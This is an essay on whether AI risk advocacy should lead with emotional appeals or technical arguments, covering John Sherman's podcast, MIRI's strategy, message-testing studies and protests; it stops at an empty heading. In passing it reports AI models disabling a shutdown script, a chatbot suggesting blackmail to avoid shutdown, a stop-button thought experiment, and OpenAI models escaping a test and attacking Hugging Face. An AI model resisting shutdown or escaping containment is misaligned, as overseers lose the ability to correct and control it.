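# Should AI risk advocacy lead with emotional appeals or technical arguments?

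## The dispute and John Sherman's approach

AI risk advocacy is the effort to persuade the public and governments that advanced artificial intelligence could do very great harm, including causing human extinction. Advocates mostly share this worry but disagree about how to raise it. Some want to open with an emotional appeal, a message meant to persuade by evoking feelings such as fear, hope, anger or love of family. Others prefer a technical framing, which presents the risk in a measured tone, using explanations of how AI systems work, expert evidence and specific policies.

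Two invented openings show the difference. Both concern extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI kills all humans. The emotional one might go like this:

> The people building the most powerful AI have said it could kill you and everyone you had breakfast with this morning, and they are building it anyway, without asking you.

And the technical one like this:

> Developers train advanced AI systems rather than writing them line by line, and nobody can yet reliably check what goals the training has produced. In experiments, some models have disabled a shutdown script to finish a task, even when plainly told to allow the shutdown. Many leading researchers rank the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Independent testing before release would be a reasonable first safeguard.

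The shutdown experiment is real. Jeffrey Ladish, whose nonprofit Palisade Research ran it, described it in 2026 on *For Humanity*, an AI Risk Network podcast hosted by John Sherman, a prominent champion of the emotional style. So the two styles can appear in the same conversation, and usually do. The dispute is only about which one an audience should hear first.

### Four choices that look like one

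Anyone planning a campaign on AI risk has at least four things to decide, and the choice between emotional and technical appeals settles only one of them, tone. Theme is a separate decision, though people often confuse the two. A speaker can lead with extinction or with present-day harms, meaning damage that people already see or expect soon, such as lost jobs, harm to children and the local effects of data centres. A mother who describes what a chatbot told her son is making an emotional appeal about a present-day harm, while a researcher who explains the shutdown experiment is making a technical argument that bears on extinction. Evidence that stories about children move people more than charts do wouldn't show whether a campaign should lead with extinction.

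Another consideration is whether the audience is the public or officials. Ladish spent his first years at Palisade doing research for policymakers and later decided that the findings needed translating for everyone else. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), he tells a room of video creators to drop terms like "mesa-optimizers", because "No one will understand you." He introduces himself to strangers in bars, airports and Ubers as an AI researcher and tells them "I think we might all die." They tend to want to hear more. This is some evidence that bluntness holds attention, at least when a friendly expert delivers it in person. It doesn't show how a congressional aide would react to the same sentence, or whether the strangers did anything about AI risk afterward.

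The last choice is who delivers the message. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, drew just over 8,000 views for everything on its own YouTube channel across 2025 and the first months of 2026, while an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored drew 1.8 million. Green's existing audience surely explains most of that gap. But outside messengers have their own opinions, and Green told the newspaper that he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us. *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* (Grace, 2026) is a milder example of using an outside messenger. In it, the researcher Katja Grace recommends a podcast in which Ben Bradford, an NPR journalist, retells her case for extinction risk with roughly the same argument.

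Real campaigns rarely change one of these at a time, so their results are hard to interpret. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, came close to doing so. His video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down did poorly at first. He replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper by Anthropic, an AI company, and the video later reached 10 million views. This is one video with no comparison group, and a click measures curiosity rather than belief. Still, it is understandable that people who make videos for a living become convinced they should lead with emotion.

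### Why researchers stayed away from the public, and what changed

According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent about a decade and hundreds of millions of dollars urging elite institutions, rather than the public, to take AI risk seriously. Part of the reasoning was that AI risk looked like a research problem, which would need a few good mathematicians rather than a large worried audience. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and which did more than any other organization to start the field, worked mainly on technical research from 2000 to about 2022, according to MIRI (2025).

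The other part was reputation. The subject sounded like science fiction, and advocates feared that a loud popular campaign would alienate the scientists and officials they were trying to win over. MIRI (2024) says it used to be advised to hoard status and credibility and not risk them by being weird. This was a sensible bet at the time, and it put people who cared about the issue inside AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Advocates also had very little to show the public before chatbots, when the threat was still a thought experiment.

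In the spring of 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, three documents brought the argument over AI risk beyond academic circles. In the first, an open letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Business Insider counted 1,125 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later passed 30,000.

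Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME magazine the same day, 29 March, said the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation". He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, a falling ceiling on the computing power anyone could use, tracking of every specialised chip sold, and a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His central argument was that nobody would get to learn from a first mistake with superhuman intelligence, because everyone would be dead. But the article is also openly emotional. He wrote that a treaty on those terms would let him and his partner hold each other and say that "maybe Nina will live", referring to a child. He thought that politicians would act only once they realised that "their own kids are going to die too".

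Readers immediately disagreed about whether this helped. On the Effective Altruism Forum, under the post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, one commenter had broken down in tears, another expected the article to alienate people and damage credibility, and a third sent it to four friends outside the field. One of the friends could not see why an AI would want to kill anyone, but thought the experts' alarm was reason enough to slow down. Another found the danger intuitive but the article overwrought, with steps missing from its argument. Four friends are too few to generalize from, but the second reaction is interesting because that reader objected to the tone and still agreed that AI needs safeguards, a much milder step than Yudkowsky's shutdown.

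The third document took the opposite approach. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word sentence that placed extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It offered no story or argument and relied on the reputations of the people who signed it. The weakness of that choice showed within a week in *Existential Risk?*, a letter to readers from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Its writer respected the scientists who had signed but still didn't see how AI could cause extinction, because the signatures showed only that experts were worried.

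The attention did not last. According to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), over the next few years people began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties, and stopped talking about the end of the world.

By then MIRI had changed course. On 29 May 2024 it published a communications strategy with the stated objective of shutting down AI development, which it planned to pursue by speaking candidly. MIRI claimed that staff at many other organisations agreed with it in private but watered down their views in public, which left room for an organisation to speak more frankly. It also argued that audiences are numb to ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) called the case for this strategy "a lot simpler and less technical" than its earlier one.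 It argued that superintelligence built too early would probably be a catastrophe on the scale of extinction, and that nobody should build it because nobody is close to ready.

MIRI's strategy pairs the most frightening theme available with a fairly plain tone, so it would be a mistake to call it an emotional appeal. In *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, one of its writers describes the strain of trying to be engaging among unusually careful colleagues and concludes that "Respectability may be overrated, but credibility is not". Candour also carries a risk, because stating a forecast flatly invites people to look up the speaker's earlier ones. When the strategy appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, one reader liked its honesty and said, just as frankly, that Yudkowsky lacked a good record of predicting AI progress.

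The main product of the new line was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, published on 16 September 2025. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list, as MIRI (2025) reported to its donors. In 2026 the institute started a news and analysis channel called AI StopWatch and gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book, suggesting that readers send a copy to a loved one.

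### Sherman's show for "regular people"

Sherman was a television news reporter who won a Peabody Award at 29, and later a duPont-Columbia Award and a national Emmy, before leaving to open Storyfarm, a storytelling and video company. In March 2023 he read Yudkowsky's article. "That one article changed my outlook on the future," he told a friend's blog (Brockel Press, *John Sherman literally everyone on Earth will die that's what he wrote*, 2023), describing himself as an optimist and a lover of technology until then. Either side of the dispute could claim him as evidence, because Yudkowsky both gave a reason why the first failure would be the last and grieved for a child. Sherman doesn't separate the two in his account, and perhaps he couldn't.

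Sherman released the first full episode of his podcast, The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity*, on 30 October 2023. It was titled "Please Look Up", and its notes opened with "How bout we choose not to just all die?" The show's notes describe it as the AI safety podcast "for regular people", with no technical background required and human extinction as its only subject. The second and third episodes nonetheless cover the alignment problem (how to make an AI pursue human values) and the interpretability problem (nobody can read what goes on inside an AI). Sherman had no objection to technical material, but he refused to make people work through it before hearing what was at stake.

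The seventh episode, "Moms Talk AI Extinction Risk" (December 2023), is the clearest example of his method. Its premise is that listeners have already heard from the experts and might like to know what ordinary mothers think. The notes include the complaint that "30-something tech dudes" believe they have permission to "toy with killing our children". This expresses fear, but more strongly anger about the lack of consent. Featuring mothers also does something an expert can't, because a mother has as much standing as anyone to object to a stranger risking her child's life, even though she has no special knowledge of whether the danger is real.

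By May 2025 CAIS had hired Sherman as its director of public engagement, to run emotional video advertising, work with influencers and build podcasts that drew on humour and parental instinct. CAIS later dismissed him. The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, includes the kind of sentence he is most quoted for. He said extinction is not academic or remote but "your family and everyone you know and love, slaughtered". This is a nearly pure example of a fear appeal, an emotional appeal that stresses a threat to the listener or to people the listener loves, because it presents the extinction of the species as the death of the listener's own family and friends.

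His tone varies. For a long time, the podcast regularly closed with a segment called a celebration of life. In an April 2026 episode, he put the chance of catastrophe within two to five years at 75 to 80 per cent and said that he was in the best mental state of his life.

In July 2025 Sherman turned the podcast's channel into a small network. One of the new shows, *Last Laugh*, uses comedians. Another, *Unsafe Mode*, is for "moms and dads", and its advertisement for a volunteer presenter, *Co-Host, Unsafe Mode*, shows that Sherman also takes a calmer approach. The network wanted a parent "gravely concerned" about extinction who could speak calmly and honestly, and it didn't require expertise. The planned subjects were deepfakes, social media, the future of school and the future of work. The presenter's private motive is therefore extinction, but the programme is largely about present-day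 harms. It differs from Sherman's "slaughtered" line in tone, theme and messenger.

Subscriber counts are an uncertain guide to how many people all this reaches. CAIS credited the podcast with over 150,000 YouTube subscribers after 18 months, and the *Unsafe Mode* advertisement promised more than 200,000. But the notes to a November 2024 interview give a view count of 3,893. On a fundraising page, The AI Risk Network's *Amplifying AI Extinction Risk Awareness Before It's Too Late*, a visitor asked why videos with so many views had so few likes and whether someone had bought the views. A team member answered that likes are optional, that ratios vary, and that the network had lately put reach first. The network was spending about $50,000 a month at the time and had received $160,000 from CAIS.

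### The complaint about marketing

Sherman thinks the people who first understood the danger have communicated it badly. In episode 24, he criticized the rationalists, a community devoted to improving its own reasoning, and the effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He argued that both groups believe AI may kill everyone, yet disdain marketing, the ordinary way to get a message to millions, because they want to keep their thinking pure. Their reluctance seems strange if the stakes are as high as they say.

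One reply on LessWrong conceded much of this. Its author thought that a norm such as aiming to explain rather than persuade keeps a community's thinking honest, but also seems to forbid some of the groundwork that collective action needs. The author would still keep the norm on that forum, even if the forum itself got little done as a result, because politics easily turns toxic and places where people reason carefully are rare enough to be worth protecting. The same people could found campaigning organisations elsewhere.

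As a defence of the forum that seems right, but it answers Sherman only if somebody actually builds the organisations.

The author suspected that too few people were doing so. The norm also has a rationale that Sherman doesn't mention. Marketing is a symmetric weapon, meaning it works equally well for true and false claims, so its success is not evidence of who is right.

Sherman has since loosened his rule about subject matter. His guests in 2026 included a campaigner against data centres and a woman who calls a chatbot her husband. In March of that year, he debated Max Winga of ControlAI on whether to raise extinction directly.

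### Argument for the public, emotion from the experts

Robert Miles, a British YouTuber, shows that technical arguments have a place outside policy papers. In a well-known video for the channel Computerphile, he imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch a cup of tea. Its owner has fitted a stop button. When the owner lunges for the button because a baby is in the robot's path, the robot fights the owner off, since it can't fetch tea if it is switched off. Miles then tries the obvious fix, which is to make the robot value being stopped exactly as much as the tea. The robot then presses the button itself straight away, because that is easier than making tea.

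Miles argues his case to the general public, with jokes. He lets viewers find out for themselves that each fix fails, which may leave them with a firmer belief than a warning would. But they have to follow the steps, and someone who leaves after a minute will have heard the story about tea without the argument.

FLI, which is led by scientists, has taken the opposite approach. Its best-known film, *Slaughterbots*, is closer to horror than to a lecture. A salesman shows off a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires a small explosive charge into the skull, and swarms of the drones then hunt down politicians and students. The computer scientist Stuart Russell appears only at the end, after the frightening scenes, to ask for action against autonomous weapons. The film is about weapons that people aim at other people, so any success it had is weak evidence about how to present extinction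 by a superintelligent machine. Suzy Shepherd's later short film, *Writing Doom*, is about superintelligence, and she discussed humour, among other things, in Future of Life Institute's *Suzy Shepherd on Imagining Superintelligence and “Writing Doom”* (2024).

These films make Sherman's complaint look too sweeping, though he would say the issue is scale. In March 2025 he interviewed FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, on his podcast. He asked what the institute was waiting for with the cryptocurrency donation of more than $650 million it had received in 2021, and requested $10 million for his own media projects. He said that with the money he could make extinction risk dinner-table conversation on every street in America within six months. FLI launched a fund for AI safety media in 2025, and by April 2026 it had backed 30 projects. The fund's application form gives a planned budget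 of $100,000 a month. At that rate, the $10 million Sherman requested would last a little over eight years.

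## What message tests show about belief and willingness to act

When Sherman asked for $10 million, he assumed that the right message, repeated widely enough, would change what people believe and then what they do. Message tests, which compare people's reactions to different messages, can check parts of this assumption. Most measure belief, and fewer measure willingness to act. A message can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

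### Fear and perceived risk

The most direct test of a fear appeal about AI is an experiment that Johanna Roniger ran with 1,200 Americans for her master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. She randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three articles. All three articles said that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or by getting out of control. One focused only on the danger, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope. None of the articles was purely technical, so the experiment compares fear with hope rather than emotion with technical argument.

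The fear article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. But only 9% of the fear article's readers rated extinction risk "extremely high" on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. The fear article's readers were also a third as likely as the control group to answer "extremely low".

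Roniger also asked readers what they had felt and how credible they found the article, then estimated how much of the effect came through each. The fear article raised readers' estimates of the risk mainly by making them afraid. Readers also trusted it less, which held their estimates down. The net effect was still an increase, though it would presumably have been larger if readers had trusted the article more.

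This kind of analysis has a weakness because Roniger could randomise the articles people read but not the feelings they had. People who already think AI is dangerous may be easier to frighten, in which case part of the link between fear and perceived risk existed before they read anything.

The results differed by policy. Support for a federal agency to regulate AI, modelled on the one that approves drugs, was higher in all three reading groups than in the control group, with no significant difference between the three. Fear increased support, but the hope article had a similar overall effect through its credibility and through efficacy, the reader's belief that a proposed action would work and can be carried out. Someone who fears AI may still not support a regulator they expect to fail. For a six-month pause in AI development, the fear article raised support the most, and hopeful feelings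 reduced it, perhaps because hopeful readers see less need to stop. A campaign for a regulator might therefore choose a different tone from a campaign for a pause.

Roniger asks people to treat these results with caution. This was her first study of the kind, done over one summer, and she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. A commenter on her write-up raised a problem that seems bigger. She used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The hope article, for instance, described work under way to reduce the risk, and that information alone, without the cheerful tone, might account for its readers' greater faith in regulation.

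Tabi Ward's honours thesis is less exposed to that problem because her team wrote two versions of a story for each of several AI risks, including biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One version followed a single victim, and the other used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Both versions made the 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, more concerned, but the victims' stories had a larger effect. This seems to be because readers found those stories more vivid, as their vividness ratings accounted for the extra concern.

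This finding is hard to apply to extinction, because the victims would number in the billions and none of them exists yet. But the most compelling story in the experiment, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one that Ward's team set in a hypothetical future rather than taking from the news. Apparently a future harm can be vivid if it happens to a particular person. Sherman's talk of "your family" may work the same way.

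### What arguments do to belief

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested arguments on the American public for AI Impacts, a research group. In the largest of their four rounds, about 500 people estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. They then read one of eleven short arguments and estimated the probability again. About 65% gave the same answer, 20% gave a higher one and 15% gave a lower one. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Typical answers were already quite high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%.

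That is a small effect. Out of 500 people, roughly 100 would move up and 75 would move down, and if people moved at random, a gap that wide would occur about one time in fifteen. The effect also reversed when people saw counterarguments. In the first round, Grace and Young printed them under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. The survey introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. It ranked third from last at raising people's estimates but third from the top when people rated how compelling they found it. Grace took this as evidence against the idea that the public can recognise a good argument. A more charitable reading is that some respondents rated it as an argument about music, which it supported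 reasonably well. Either way, how compelling people say a message is is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, which is a problem for any test that relies on asking them.

The argument from expert opinion did worst, but its text implied that experts put the risk at about 5%, so anyone who started with a higher estimate had a good reason to lower it. That makes the result weaker evidence against campaigns that rely on expert signatures than it seems.

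A longer argument made in person changed people's views more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk that March. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising common counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 filled in the survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, assuming AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

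The jump in the median exaggerates how much people's answers changed. People chose between seven ranges, so the median could only move in large steps, and it moved by one range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer.

Newcomers' estimates moved most. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while of the ten self-described experts, none raised theirs and two lowered them. This could be because the talk conveyed real information and the experts had less to learn, or because newcomers feel more pressure to agree with a confident speaker. Without a comparison group, we can't separate these explanations, and Soares is reporting on his own talk. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed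 beforehand that extinction risk should be a global priority. The result is decent evidence that argument can move interested people who are already worried, but weak evidence about people who would never have come.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes what people believe about it. Among 718 readers, it made little or no difference. To check that a single reading session could shift opinion at all, they gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of published writing about catastrophic risks and severe harms from AI. These readers had a much darker view of AI's effect on society afterward. The Bayes factor was above 147,000, meaning the data were more than 147,000 times more probable if opinion had changed than if it hadn't.

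The evidence was inconclusive on whether the packet made readers more worried about humans losing control of AI, the belief closest to extinction risk. Readers did become less confident that safety testing works, with a Bayes factor of about 37. This probably matters to advocates who follow a warning with a request for independent testing, because the warning may reduce the confidence in testing that the request depends on.

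Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's substance matters more than its style, but their evidence concerns human-sounding vocabulary. They did not vary how emotional the texts were.

### Which messages people would act on

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which messages encourage mobilisation, meaning action on a concern, such as signing a petition, writing to a representative or protesting. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and extinction. Each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

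Each person saw 15 screens of four messages, so each of the 18 messages appeared about 3.3 times per person and about 3,500 times across the whole sample. The ranking is therefore unlikely to be due to chance differences in who saw which messages. Jobs came first, and children also did very well. Extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of the six.

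A forced choice of this kind only ranks messages against each other. Suppose that a message about jobs persuades 12 people in 100 to sign a petition who otherwise wouldn't, a message about extinction persuades 8, and the other themes fall in between. Extinction would come last, but it would also come last if it persuaded nobody or even put a few people off, and the survey results could look the same. In this scoring, zero means that people picked a message as best and worst equally often, so a message with a negative score is weaker than its rivals but may still be quite effective. Only a comparison with people who saw no message could show whether it works. The paper's conclusion that such abstract risks "fail to mobilize concern or action" therefore goes beyond the data.

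Another reason for caution is that respondents were judging what they found compelling, the same kind of judgement that favoured the argument about music. Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. One message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real lowered the average for the whole mental health category, whose other two messages averaged zero. A single sentence could have lowered the extinction theme's result in the same way, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme generally mattered more than the tactic a message used.

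Social Change Lab, a British group that studies social movements, ran a stronger test in March 2026, a preregistered randomised trial with 3,467 British adults. Participants read about harms from AI, and the researchers measured their willingness to act. In its funding proposal on Manifund, the Lab had promised to look at real actions as well as stated intentions, and over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

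The scores must be relative, with 100 marking the top of the table, because environmental harms can't have moved every reader to act. Extinction's score of 14 means that it did far worse than environmental harms, not that 14% of readers were willing to do something about it. The scores also don't show how many more people would act after reading about extinction than after reading nothing.

Jobs came first in the American survey, which had no environmental theme, but scored only moderately in Britain. A possible reason comes from the American researchers' focus groups, where people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political issue and tended to think retraining was their own responsibility. Extinction came last in both studies, which used different methods in different countries, so its weakness as a lead message (the first thing an audience is told) is the best-supported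 finding in this area.

The news affects message tests, so their results may not last. Anger about child safety surged in the British participants' written answers during the week when a scandal over sexualised images made with the chatbot Grok peaked.

Several of these researchers have a professional stake in the answer. Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which runs communications campaigns about AI, and a third author works for Blue State, a campaign agency. Social Change Lab advises campaigning groups and funders, and Soares leads MIRI. Their interests don't all favor the same answer, since Soares would like arguments about extinction to work and Seismic's strategy is to start from present-day harms.

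None of the rankings is evidence against emotional appeals. Messages about children are as emotional as anything in this debate, and people in Seismic's focus groups kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two teenagers who killed themselves after long involvement with chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to be emotionally resonant. They object to opening with extinction, and a campaign could follow their advice while becoming more emotional.

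### Do people shut out talk of death?

Trippenbach and colleagues' first explanation for why extinction messages do badly comes from terror management theory, psychological research on how people cope with knowing they will die. It holds that a reminder of death causes anxiety, and that people protect themselves by clinging to their existing view of the world and by minimising or rejecting the reminder. A slogan like "everyone dies" would then catch people's attention but lose it almost at once. The researchers call their use of the theory "inferential" because nobody had tested it on messages about AI.

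Roniger's experiment is a partial test of the theory, and the results count against it. If readers had defended themselves by denying the danger, the fear article should have produced more answers of "extremely low" than the control group gave, but it produced only a third as many. Its readers were also somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information and start conversations about AI risk, which would be unlikely if they wanted to avoid the subject.

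The theory could still be right. Readers found the fear article less credible, and disbelief could be a defence against fear. Roniger's participants had also agreed to read an article for a study, whereas someone who sees the same message on a phone can scroll past it. If people mostly avoid such messages within the first second, an experiment that gives them the text to read will miss that avoidance.

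Even so, death doesn't seem to explain why some messages are stronger than others. The stories that came up in Seismic's focus groups were about dead teenagers. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an awkward example, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with moving public opinion. They answer that millions of people in 1983 could still remember bombed cities. This is plausible, but it relies mostly on another of their explanations, that people struggle to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. That explanation also fits Ward's results, and it supports a more hopeful prediction for advocates, that catastrophe should become easier to talk about once there is a real event to point to.

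### The escape of OpenAI's models

Such an event happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. Booth (2026) reported in TIME, in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, that the models hacked the systems surrounding the test, got out, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. The immediate damage was limited.

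Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, was running focus groups on AI risk at the time, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial to register their reactions as they listened. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that the script in late July argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August, the firm replaced these warnings with a plain account of the Hugging Face attack. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to conservatives as well.

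Focus groups are small, and this was not a controlled comparison. The August script also admitted that the subject sounds like Hollywood, and it replaced a weak line about AI making people dumber with one about AI being dehumanising. Any of these changes could have helped. But the effect was large enough to surprise the firm, which had expected that starting with familiar problems would be enough to make the later ones believable.

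The account of the attack has features of both a technical argument and an emotional appeal. It is evidence about how AI systems behave, and it frightened people.

Engagious recommends presenting present-day harms first, then the escape, then catastrophe, and finally specific regulations, which keeps extinction in the message but places it near the end. This approach depends on one theme not distracting people from another, and experiments at the University of Zurich with more than 10,000 people support that assumption.

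In July, participants backed all six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems, a compulsory "kill switch" and tighter controls on chip exports, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The measures needed less groundwork than the firm had planned. Their advocates may not have to persuade anyone about extinction. A pause is a much bigger demand, and Roniger's frightening article had its clearest advantage there.

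## From public concern to political pressure

Most people in the United States and Britain already want governments to regulate AI. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an October 2025 Gallup poll in which 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security, even if they slowed progress. In Britain, 89% want an independent regulator with real enforcement powers, and only 15% think there is enough regulation now.

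Very few of these people do anything about it, although the protests are growing. On 28 February 2026, PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI systems, helped organise a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. PauseAI (2026) put the turnout at more than 300 and called the march the largest protest so far specifically about AI. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* gives a similar estimate and notes that a PauseAI protest the previous summer attracted a few dozen people. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, reports about 1,000 people at a PauseAI rally on 21 November.

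Campaigns against data centres have achieved much more. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of at least 75 projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict it.

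### Why concern stays private

Contacting a politician takes more time and confidence than answering a poll. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer describes spending about six hours on their first cold email. At the meeting that followed, the politician's aide said that AI policy was another department's responsibility and that no constituent had ever raised it. Given the polls, the volunteer found this hard to believe, but later accepted that people can be concerned without contacting a politician. Volunteers now share sample emails and compare the replies.

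Sherman offered a related explanation in an April 2026 episode from The AI Risk Network, saying that most people already understand the risk but feel powerless. In other words, they lack efficacy. This would help explain why data centres are different. A resident who opposes one can name the site and the officials with the power to refuse it. The issue also has salience, meaning that people rank it high among important problems, because 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about their electricity rates. Someone who fears extinction has no equivalent planning meeting to attend, and changing how advocates open their message won't create one.

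Even people committed to AI safety hold back from protest. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said on Sherman's podcast that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* notes that only a little over 1,000 people had committed to a march on Washington named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, fewer than work on AI safety.

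### Elmore's moral case

Elmore set out her case for public advocacy in 2023. She distinguished an inside game (working within companies and governments) from an outside game (putting pressure on them), and argued that the field had neglected the outside game. Her model is animal welfare. The Humane League negotiates with food companies but also holds protests, and companies have more reason to deal with it because a more radical group might otherwise break into their farms and film the animals.

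She chose a global, indefinite pause as the message because it is hard to misunderstand. "Align AI" needs a long explanation, and "regulate AI" could mean many conflicting things. A pause also shifts the burden of proof, since companies would have to show that a system was safe before building it. She thinks advocates should convey the purpose of a law and let legislators and policy specialists work out the details.

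Her case is partly moral, because she feels it is wrong to know about such a danger and not warn the public. She also thinks safety researchers inside AI companies confuse people, who don't expect someone who considers a technology deadly to help build it. By 2025 her tone was angrier. In *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes*, Elmore (2025) says she feels "betrayed" by effective altruists who let the industry charm and intimidate them.

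This is an emotional appeal, but it relies on conscience and indignation more than on fear. A listener doesn't need to know how a model works to object to a company gambling with other people's lives. But the objection only holds if the risk is real, and Elmore still depends on technical evidence to show that.

She conceded that publicity could make the issue partisan. Her nightmare was that Donald Trump would adopt the slogan "Pause AI" and his opponents would then reject any pause because he had asked for it. She thought that AI would become political with or without her, and that a broad coalition was the best protection.

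### Sherman and the data centres

PauseAI's February 2026 training conference in Brussels combined direct engagement with politicians and public protest. PauseAI planned for volunteers to attend a session inside the European Parliament and then demonstrate in the square outside. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that several of them later met their own members of the Parliament.

Sherman and Max Winga of ControlAI held their debate there, and Sherman's podcast released it on 15 March. The notes to The AI Risk Network's *We Debated the Future of AI Safety in Brussels* (2026) mention a case for leading with extinction and a case for starting with harms people already feel, without attributing either to a speaker. Winga probably argued for leading with extinction, since ControlAI raises it directly with politicians. On the wider strategy, Sherman said that nothing was working fast enough, that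 laws and treaties alone would not save anyone, and that the goal should be to make unsafe AI bad for business.

He had been exploring this idea since January, when he interviewed Peter Sparber, who once helped the tobacco industry fight off regulation. Sparber argued that powerful industries can outlast public outrage but worry about liability, investors and local resistance. Two weeks later Maxime Fournes, the head of PauseAI Global, discussed using job losses, harm to young people and data centres to lead people toward concern about extinction.

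Sherman tried this out in May on Elena Schlossberg, who had founded a coalition in Prince William County, Virginia, after Amazon quietly proposed a data centre there in 2014. The coalition showed that 97% of the electricity from a proposed transmission line would go to Amazon, although the public would pay for the line. It lost at first but eventually won. It drew on anger, but also on the 97% figure and a policy for making the company pay.

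Schlossberg had never heard the case for extinction risk the way Sherman presented it. She didn't accept that AI would become self-aware, but she could imagine people relying on a system that made a fatal mistake, as in the film *WarGames*. When Sherman asked how ten minutes on extinction would be received at one of her meetings, Schlossberg was encouraging. She thought both causes led to the same demand, to slow down. One friendly conversation with an experienced campaigner is weak evidence about her neighbours, but it does suggest that people can join for one reason and later find another plausible.

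It is less clear that local victories slow down AI. Prince William County still has roughly 130 data centres, with another 130 planned. In another episode, Jon Billow, whose firm installs electrical equipment in data centres, told Sherman that about five manufacturers supply the critical power equipment and that all have long backlogs. If the supply of equipment is the main limit on construction, stopping one site may just free its equipment for another.

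A broad coalition also changes the message. PauseAI ran the London march with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on existing harms. Transformer reported that many marchers were worried about water use and creative work, and that one speaker talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. A marcher who had come over extinction risk left feeling that the event had mostly been a protest against big technology companies.

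### The insiders' objections

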